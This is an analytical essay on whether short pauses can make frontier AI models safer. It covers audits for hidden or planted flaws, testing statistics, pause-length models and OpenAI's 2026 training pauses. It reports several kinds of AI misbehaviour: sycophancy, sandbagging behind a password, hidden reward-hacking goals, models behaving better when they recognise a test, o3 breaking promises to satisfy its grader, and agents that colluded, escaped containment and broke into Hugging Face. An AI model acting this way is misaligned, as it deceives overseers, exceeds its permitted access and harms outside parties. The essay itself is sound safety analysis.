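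By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but caused trouble together. One was a new reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI thought the new rewards had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

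The pre-release tests and a small user trial had mostly looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, and it decided to go ahead. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

OpenAI's return to an earlier model to remove sycophancy is probably the closest AI parallel to the Airbus A320 recall, in which most airlines also went back to earlier software. OpenAI didn't need to locate the sycophancy in the weights or be sure of its cause.

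But sycophancy is easy to notice because it shows up in ordinary conversations every day. A rollback is also much less useful when the earlier version already has the worrying disposition, or when people are worried about the new model's capability itself.

### Looking for a disposition that nobody has described

Wang and colleagues say theirs was a fairly easy case because they knew what the bad behaviour was, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model before and after a short period of fine-tuning. Encouragingly, when they did without the questions and looked only at how the features responded to the training data, they still found the toxic persona among the 100 features that had increased most.

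Auditing games test this more strictly. One group trains a model to have a flaw, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective connected with reward hacking and to conceal it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

The UK government's AI Security Institute organised a harder game about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the input contained a password. The others did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

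The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that had no bad disposition. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

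The blue team restored every sandbagging model's full ability by training it on a single correct answer from the test in question. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the training did not settle which ones had been. As with the 787's batteries, engineers could deal with the problem without diagnosing it. But training on one kind of task did not remove sandbagging on another. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that underperforms for its own reasons may be harder to fix than one with a password.

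One game with a handful of models is weak evidence of how often audits succeed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

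Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the hidden behaviour in about 36% of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped on some models but did worse overall, partly because the agent struggled to interpret their results. On the models trained hardest to hide the behaviour, the average success rate was only 22%, and no tool did much better than conversation.

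A more capable auditor would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, which was already a small model when the study came out. But an audit that succeeds half the time when there is definitely something to find is not a strong basis for declaring a model clean.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Nearly all of these experiments used flaws that researchers had planted. Planting a flaw is the only way to know the right answer, but it makes the results hard to apply to a commercial model.

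Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, a short period of fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a disposition that develops over months of training may be more spread out. But planted flaws may also be harder to find, since researchers often train the model to hide them. Taylor and colleagues note that a naturally sandbagging model might reason about its strategy where testers could read it, while their own model did not need to.

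So far, some natural flaws have been easier to find than others. GPT-4o's sycophancy was obvious within days, and reward hacking is fairly visible because someone can check whether a program does what it should. Developers know much less about natural dispositions that rarely appear in a model's behavior, because they hear only about the ones somebody has found.

### Models that recognise a test

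*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, though at an extremely low rate. The paper calls this rate a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from such remarks. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take a harmful opportunity that the testers had staged, which suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests had depended on recognising them.

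Attempts to remove deception are harder to judge when a model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding information from the people they work for. The models took fewer covert actions in later tests, but the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. The drop alone doesn't show whether a model had become less inclined to deceive or better at noticing when someone was checking.

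### Models that side with their grader

A model that always does what its developer wants and a model that always does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and that had received no safety training.

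They made two copies of each version and trained them on opposite sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader wanted honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish their task only by breaking the promise.

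| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. Both versions tended to follow the grader, the later one far more strongly. The later version could be perfectly honest, but this depended largely on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

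Højmark and colleagues saw the same trend on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and the leaders differed only in the style of code they preferred. The trend was clear on some tests and weak on others. They also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified that party in most cases. Since the o3 versions had no safety training, the results don't show how a released model would behave.

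Unlike the poisoned recipes, this disposition arose without anyone at OpenAI setting out to create it. It is also hard to remove, because further training rewards good behaviour whatever the reason for it. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct.

A little mathematics shows how such a habit could spread. Suppose a model thinks about what its grader wants in a share *p* of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of *s*, and the others earn *l*. The model's average reward is then

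*ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*.

In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes the log-odds of the habit by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*), where *p* is how often the model thinks about the grader, and *s* and *l* are its average rewards when it does and when it doesn't. If thinking about the grader earns even slightly more reward, the habit grows, but slowly while it is rare. For the same difference in reward, the change is about 25 times larger at *p* = 50% than at *p* = 1%. The habit may never become common if the model first learns to do the tasks well in the ordinary way, because *l* then rises to match *s*.

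Training on a wider variety of tasks can favor the habit of working out what the grader wants. Skill at one kind of task may be of little use in another, but this habit is useful in all of them, so every new kind of task can reinforce it. In the same simple model, greater variety makes the habit more likely to take over, provided that thinking about the grader gets more reward on average than ordinary skill does and carries over between tasks at least as well. Researchers don't yet know how well this holds for large models.

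If it holds, it strengthens premise 3, because there may be no single bad grader for a developer to rewrite. The habit could arise from many different tasks, most with sensible rewards, and training on varied tasks also helps make a model generally capable.

### The five tests applied to trained models

The five tests for a local defect give different results for the insecure code, the sycophantic GPT-4o and the versions of o3 that sided with the grader.

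| Test | Insecure code | GPT-4o's sycophancy | o3 siding with its grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from a standard | Yes | Yes, OpenAI's own rules discourage it | Yes, developers want models to follow their intentions |
| Has a place | Yes, in the training data and in a few internal features | Partly, in a suspected mix of rewards | Not so far |
| Repair leaves the rest alone | Mostly | No, the rollback removed the whole update | No proven repair |
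| A check shows success | Partly, since some triggers may remain | Yes, in everyday use | Not by ordinary tests, though contrasting documents can help |
| Rest can be trusted | No, the damage spread far beyond code | Partly, since other tests had missed it | No, it casts doubt on other tests of behaviour |

Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that a general system never contains a discrete fault. Researchers have found bad dispositions with a known cause and a recognisable internal basis, and have removed most of the resulting behaviour with a few hundred examples. A few weeks' pause could easily be long enough for that. The premise is more plausible for dispositions like o3's, which arise from training as a whole.

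All three cases do badly on the last test. Unlike an aircraft with one cracked bolt, a model that has learned one bad habit may well have others, because the same training produced all its dispositions.

Removing a known behaviour is also much easier than showing that no others remain. Suppose a model had five hidden dispositions, and an auditor had a 58% chance of finding each one, the best average rate in AuditBench. If the chances were independent, the auditor would find all five only about 7% of the time. The auditor also wouldn't know that there were five, so after finding and fixing three, it would have no obvious reason to keep looking.

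## What a few weeks or months of waiting can establish

Once a developer has fixed the bad dispositions it knows about, it would naturally use the rest of a pause for further tests. If several weeks of testing reveal no others, the developer has learned something, and it is fairly easy to calculate how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model has a fixed probability *p* of failing each time somebody uses it, and that testers run *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make a clean run very unlikely, so the testers can reject any value that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

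(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report an operation as free of complications. A surgeon who has had no complications in 100 operations can't rule out a risk of 3%.

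An AI developer can run far more trials than a surgeon. Suppose it runs a million tests a day for 14 days and the model passes them all. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 14 million. If customers then use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 214 failures a day. After 90 days of perfect results, the limit would be about 33 failures a day.

The true number may well be zero. How much 214 failures a day would matter depends on their severity, from hardly at all if each were a clumsy sentence to a great deal if each were an agent breaking into another company's computers.

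Two weeks is plenty of time to find a common flaw. At a million uses a day, a flaw that appears once in a million uses has a 63% chance of showing up on the first day and less than a one in a million chance of staying hidden for all 14. Rarer flaws take proportionally longer to find, so a 90-day wait can reveal flaws only about six times rarer than a 14-day wait can.

All this assumes that the tests resemble real use. If only a share *s* of the tests resembles the situations in which the flaw would show, the effective number of tests is *sn*. If *s* is one in a thousand, 14 million tests count as only 14,000, and the flaw could appear in up to about one in 4,700 of those situations. If 1% of customers' uses are like this, the limit is about 2,100 failures a day. If *s* is zero, no number of tests can set a limit.

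A developer rarely knows *s*. For the model that misbehaved when someone mentioned a fishing trip, it would have been close to zero unless a tester had included fishing in a test. It is also low if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, as some models seem to. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the effective number of tests is halved again. A developer might therefore learn more from a week of inventing different tests than from a month of repeating the old ones.

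Some statisticians object to using the rule by itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the test results with prior knowledge of the risk. It also warns that a cautious upper limit can lead to poor decisions if someone later treats it as the best estimate. This advice is sensible for a familiar operation but harder to apply to a new frontier model, because people disagree about what is already known.

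### The limits of testing software

Engineers who build control systems for aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what somebody should expect after watching a program run without failure for a time *t*₀. If that person starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate, the chance that the program will run for a further time *t* without failing is

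*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has even odds of lasting as long again. For the AI model in the example, uses are a better measure than days. Customers would use it 14 million times in about 20 minutes, so an observer with no other information would give even odds of a failure within 20 minutes of release. After 90 days of testing, that time would be a little over two hours.

Developers also have other information, such as how their earlier models turned out. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of evidence too. If a method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and nobody had a firm opinion of it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer with eight good models behind it could be 90% confident in the ninth, provided the ninth is much like the others. That is doubtful when the new model is worrying because it is more capable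 than its predecessors. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining a good track record with a long clean test would raise confidence, but not dramatically.

Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. The engineers needed almost 12 times as much total testing to make the program less than four times as reliable. Testing tends to reveal frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are hard to find and each repair improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

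Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. They considered a flight control system allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Engineers who ran one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

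AI developers are better off in this respect because they can run thousands of copies of a model cheaply and test short tasks much faster than customers will bring them. Butler and Finelli found that this kind of acceleration can greatly shorten the wait for a failure. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls from over a million years to 16 days. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

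Acceleration doesn't help much with behaviour that develops slowly. If an agent starts to cut corners only after two months on the same project, a 14-day test will miss it however many copies take part, unless the testers can convincingly fake the first two months. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects this to become more of a problem, because more capable models are starting to have flaws that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of agents, and these are harder to bring out in a short period.

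These limits still apply to ordinary software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 2010 international safety standard that still describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by testing. One response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed better protection had to provide separate safety mechanisms.

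### Why a repaired part needs less evidence

Regulators sometimes let a grounded aircraft fly again despite the weakness of testing. Boeing did not need to run the 787 for a million years to check its new battery system, because the change left most of the evidence about the aircraft unaffected.

In the usual reasoning, as Littlewood and Strigini describe it, engineers redesign a weak part and show by testing that it is better than the old one. If they understand how that part affects the rest of the system, they can conclude that the whole is at least as reliable as before, without reassessing other parts such as an aircraft's wings and radio.

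Physical parts also tend to behave continuously. A bolt that holds at twice its normal load will almost certainly hold at every smaller load, so one harsh test covers a range of ordinary conditions. Software generally doesn't behave this way. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from unexpected combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress, so a program can pass a very hard test and then fail on an input that looks easy.

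The argument can go wrong even for hardware. Strengthening one part of a structure sometimes shifts the strain to another part that can't bear it. A software repair may introduce a new fault, and only running the program for a long time can give much confidence that it hasn't. Some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

Fine-tuning a language model looks more like the bad case than the good one. It adjusts weights that the model uses for many purposes, so a developer can't assume that earlier results for other behaviour still hold. The changes could be harmless, but the developer has to check, and in this respect a repaired model is closer to a new system than to an old one with a new part.

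By contrast, a developer can add a safeguard outside the model, such as an output filter or a block on an agent's internet access, without changing any weights. Engineers can then test the safeguard on its own, somewhat as they could test Boeing's battery enclosure. The comparison is imperfect because a filter has to handle an open-ended range of inputs. Blocking a network connection is much simpler, and a few weeks may be enough to show that it works.

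### A simple model of how long to wait

Besides learning from tests during a pause, researchers might develop better ways to look inside models or train them. A deliberately crude model with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how long it is worth waiting for these advances.

Let *B* be the benefit of learning everything that a pause could teach. Researchers learn at a rate λ, so that after *T* months they have gained a share 1 − e^(−λ*T*) of the benefit. Each month of delay costs *c*. The net value of the pause is

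*V*(*T*) = *B*(1 − e^(−λ*T*)) − *cT*.

At time *T*, waiting slightly longer brings in benefit at a rate of λ*B*e^(−λ*T*) a month, which shrinks as the easy lessons run out, and costs *c* a month. The pause should end when the two are equal:

*T* = ln(λ*B*/*c*)/λ.

This applies only if λ*B* is greater than *c*. Otherwise even the first day of the pause loses more than it gains, so the best length is zero.

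With *c* at 5 a month, the results depend heavily on how fast people learn:

| Learning rate (λ, per month) | Benefit of learning everything (*B*) | Best length of pause | Net value at best length | Net value of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 months | 80 | 80 |
| 1/60 | 100 | None | 0 | −10 |
| 1/60 | 1,000 | 72 months | 339 | 34 |

The first row resembles an ordinary repair. Engineers learn most of what they need within a few months, so waiting longer adds little. In the second row, learning is 60 times slower, and a three-month pause is a waste. In the third row, learning is just as slow but ten times as much is at stake. The best pause lasts about six years, and a three-month pause would achieve only a tenth of its net gain.

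So someone who thinks alignment is slow, difficult work has no particular reason to favour a three-month pause as a compromise, and should want either no pause or a very long one, depending on the stakes. In the third row, though, three months would still be better than nothing, and it may be the longest pause anyone can get.

The model counts only what people learn during a pause. Its most obvious omission is the harm that the pause prevents while it lasts, which was the main benefit of grounding the Comet in April 1954. If a pause prevented harm worth 4 a month, the net loss from each month of waiting would fall from 5 to 1, and the best length in the second row would rise from zero to about 31 months. If the pause prevented more harm than the delay caused, there would be no reason to end it.

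The model also treats the harm from delay as constant, although it would probably jump if a rival were about to catch up. It assumes that learning is gradual, although a single discovery might settle a question at once. Researchers would learn some of the same things without a pause, so λ should cover only the extra learning that a pause allows. Nobody knows the true values of *B* and λ.

Uncertainty about λ is a reason to review a pause early. Suppose *B* is 100 and learning is equally likely to be fast or slow, as in the first two rows. A fixed three-month pause has an expected value of about 35. If researchers could tell after one month whether learning was fast or slow, they could end the pause at once if it was slow and continue to three months if it was fast, which would raise the expected value to about 38. The gain is small but would be larger if delay were more harmful or if a slow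 start were a reason for a much longer pause.

### When the danger grows with capability

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which appeared in the autumn, presents a more detailed model. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes most of the key numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Many people would put the risk far lower, and surveys of AI researchers have reported medians of 5% to 10%.

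The developer in Gan's model divides its computing power among serving customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Danger comes both from running a model of a given capability and from advancing to a more capable one. Pausing capability research removes the second danger for the length of the pause but leaves the first.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies both dangers by e^(−*S*). At the usual level of spending, a month of research reduces all later danger by 8.3%. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety, this knowledge grows only about 2.7 times as fast, because extra effort brings diminishing returns. The danger then halves every 2.9 months.

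At that rate, 14 days of nothing but safety research at the start of the period would reduce later danger by about a tenth, and 90 days would halve it. If development then continued as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71% with the 14-day pause, or about 50% with the 90-day pause. The longer pause looks very worthwhile on these figures, though the developer would have to stop serving customers during it.

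But the 8.3% rests on a judgment by the AI Futures Project that a system of strict safety reviews could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan represented those reviews as a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match. The model can't be evidence that pauses work, because it was built on the assumption that a year-long pause would work well. It is more useful for showing what else would have to be true for pauses to work.

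Gan considers developers that stop capability research, move the freed computing power to safety, and later resume the same development path they would have followed without the pause. Gan caps the delay at 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. If only total risk matters, the best choice under these assumptions is either no pause or the full 12 months.

If knowledge keeps its full value, a month of learning reduces the danger of waiting another month, because the model that is still running becomes safer. It also reduces the remaining danger that further learning could remove. Both fall in the same proportion, so if the first month is worthwhile, every later month is too.

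In the simple model, the best pause was of intermediate length because each month of delay added the same loss. Gan's comparison includes no such loss, but when he adds the services that customers lose, an intermediate length can again be best. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, then among plans of one type that keep the danger below a set limit, the one with the smallest loss begins with 7.5 months of only safety research.

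An early pause exposes people to little risk because the models running at that point are not very dangerous, and nearly all the danger still lies ahead. With safety spending at its usual level, waiting starts to increase the risk about 16 months into the 18-month period. By then the existing model is dangerous, and stopping research does not protect people from it.

Gan's longest example uses the same limit, about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. He assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, but that half the early knowledge goes out of date as models improve. A developer that paused immediately would then need 35.5 months of learning to keep its later models under the limit, but it has only 12 before the rival catches up. Under the standard assumptions, it would still need 17.2 months.

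Most of the difference between the plan that needs a 17.2-month pause and the one that needs only 7.5 months comes from what the developer does afterwards. In the first plan, the developer goes back to using 5% of its computing power for safety once the pause ends. In the second, it uses about 40%. If Gan is even roughly right, people who argue over the length of a pause should argue at least as much about what follows it.

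In the model, a 12-month pause at the start would also lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points even if safety research taught nobody anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the dangerous stages faster and spends less time in them. This result assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one through the same stages. Critics of pauses worry that the unused computing power would instead lead to a sudden and poorly controlled jump when the pause ended.

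### How much delay a short wait produces

A 12-month halt is much more drastic than anything developers have tried. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed would only delay the use of each new model in AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how such waits would affect the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

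A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the rule applies to every new model. They are still short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Gould and Bostock think this falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. In the third row of the simple model, where learning is slow and the stakes are high, four months of delay would capture about 14% of the net gain.

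A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is weak support for a figure as exact as 126 days. The general point is more reliable. Making people wait for the newest tool doesn't slow them much if the previous tool is nearly as good, and it would slow them more if each new model were a large improvement on the last.

Besides imposing a delay, such a rule gives testers two weeks or two months with each model before it starts to influence its successors. The statistical rule of three describes the limits of what they can establish in that time. They are likely to catch a flaw as obvious as GPT-4o's sycophancy, but will probably miss a rare one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

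### Whether AI could speed up the learning

All these estimates would change if AI did much of the safety research. There is some evidence that it already speeds up AI research in general. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times.

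That estimate concerns progress in making AI more capable. Alignment research may not speed up as much, since it's often less clear what counts as success. If AI did double the rate of learning in the slow, high-stakes case, the best pause would shorten from 72 months to 57. The net value of a three-month pause would rise from 34 to 80, still only 14% of the best pause's net value. If AI made learning ten times faster, the best pause would be 21 months.

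Faster learning can also make a pause worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. In the slow case with lower stakes, AI would have to more than triple the rate of learning to justify any pause. With a tenfold increase, the best pause would last about seven months.

AI labour can easily raise the number of tests, *n*, by writing and grading them. Raising *s*, the share that resembles the dangerous situations, is harder because it requires thinking of circumstances that nobody has considered. An AI system might be good at this, but if it has the same blind spots or bad disposition as the model under test, a huge number of extra tests might add very little. People would then have to check that system too, with much the same tools and the same doubts.

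Gan tests whether it is better to pause later, when more capable models can do better safety research, by letting the productivity of that research triple as models improve. This change alone makes no difference, and a 12-month pause is still best at the very start. Starting later helps noticeably only if half the early knowledge also goes out of date. The best starting point is then about nine months in, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. That is a modest gain for allowing nine more months of progress, especially since a developer might misjudge the moment and stop too late.

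Lifland's estimate of many years already allows for AI's help, although he calls the companies' plans for using it "nebulous". Amodei is more hopeful. Much of their disagreement is about λ, the speed at which researchers can make AI safer, and nobody has measured it yet.

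## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

Between late July and the start of October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models after AI agents had left their restricted environments. Between those two pauses, it held back work on Astra because of what that model could do. The company thus faced gaps in its security, doubts about its models' dispositions and uncertainty about Astra's general capability.

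### The Hugging Face incident

The trouble reached a crisis during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies for customers. It intended the agents to work separately and offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, also took part. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with two METR researchers, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*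 that agents in separate test environments had worked together for days to get credit for cheating.

OpenAI had already tried a quick repair. According to its August technical report, investigators found on 5 July that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. Staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet through a different flaw. A team inside the company had noticed some of the odd behaviour in late May, but the people who led the July repair did not understand its significance and treated it as a local software defect.

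OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got out. On 20 July, the company connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and it announced this the next day.

### When the July pause took place

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work on different days, which is one reason accounts of the first pause disagree. It halted ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the family of research models behind the attack, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case.

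The best-known stoppage was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) presented it as starting on 18 August, the day OpenAI publicly described it. Deutscher's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) described it as a response to the discovery that Astra might be dangerous. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the slowdown began.

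Neither date fits what OpenAI wrote. On 18 August it described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates it to late July. The pause therefore almost certainly began in late July, in response to the attack, and ended in the first half of August.

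OpenAI did not set a precise condition for ending the pause. In its 21 July announcement, it had promised strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it patched the vulnerabilities. It later said it had used the two weeks to secure its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and monitor more of its work.

### The Astra hold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will respond to dangerous capabilities, has a top level called Critical. A model at this level for cybersecurity could break into many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level, which no earlier model had reached.

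Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Another model from the same family was involved in some of the activity inside OpenAI's network, but its post-training was different.

The two worries were still connected, because weak containment made Astra's skill at breaking into systems more alarming. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped at least three times in the preceding three weeks.

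OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and each piece could resume once it met them. On 18 August many pieces were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first.

The company also had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold because of both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results. The condition for lifting this hold was more demanding than for anything else OpenAI paused that summer. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding."

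### How the Astra hold ended

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September. The company announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, then released the model two days later.

The capability hold ended after OpenAI confirmed that Astra had the capability it feared, which a few weeks of testing can be enough to do. During one test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI changed the protections around the capability and the model's willingness to use it. On a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the rest, about one request in 12. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders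 wider access later.

It is less clear that the large run met its condition for restarting. As late as 26 August, OpenAI repeated that it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. When it explained the restart on 1 September, it said it had introduced new safety and security requirements, and mentioned higher standards for the training environment. It also reported better behaviour from Astra in the same announcement, so it may well have had the evidence it wanted. But it had not said beforehand what result would keep the run on hold, so an outsider could not have told whether it had met the condition.

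According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the standard itself, the Preparedness Framework, during the hold because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. The company also ran most of the tests and decided whether Astra had passed.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an internal research model training on a search task got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. It took two and a half hours to end the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the shutdown mechanism had failed. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause activity within 30 minutes of a serious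 alert unless they could show it was a false alarm.

OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the earlier ones, but it stopped training and evaluating its latest models and using them with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the decision to the company's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But that behavior dated from the summer, and the condition for resuming training concerned the new escape. According to Kahn, OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had checked its fix for the gap and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses).

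OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape and less than a week after it announced the pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had barred internet access and assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use.

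| Hold | Trigger | What stopped | Main changes | Stated exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July pause | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring, with more alignment training | No exact condition; time to secure and test research environments |
| Astra hold | OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability | Astra work that lacked the new security | Stricter isolation and monitoring, then firmer refusals and limited access | Each piece of work had to meet the new security standard |
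| Hold on the largest run | Both of the above | One large run for future versions of Astra | A more secure training environment, with smaller runs to study behaviour | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| September pause | An agent reached a public chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Offline environments, which AI agents then attacked | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further red-teaming |

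### Changes to the surroundings

Most of OpenAI's changes in those ten weeks were to the systems around its models, not to the models' dispositions. It separated risky work from the internet and other internal systems, and removed shared services that agents might exploit. It also put several independent barriers around each environment, so that one failure would no longer let an agent out.

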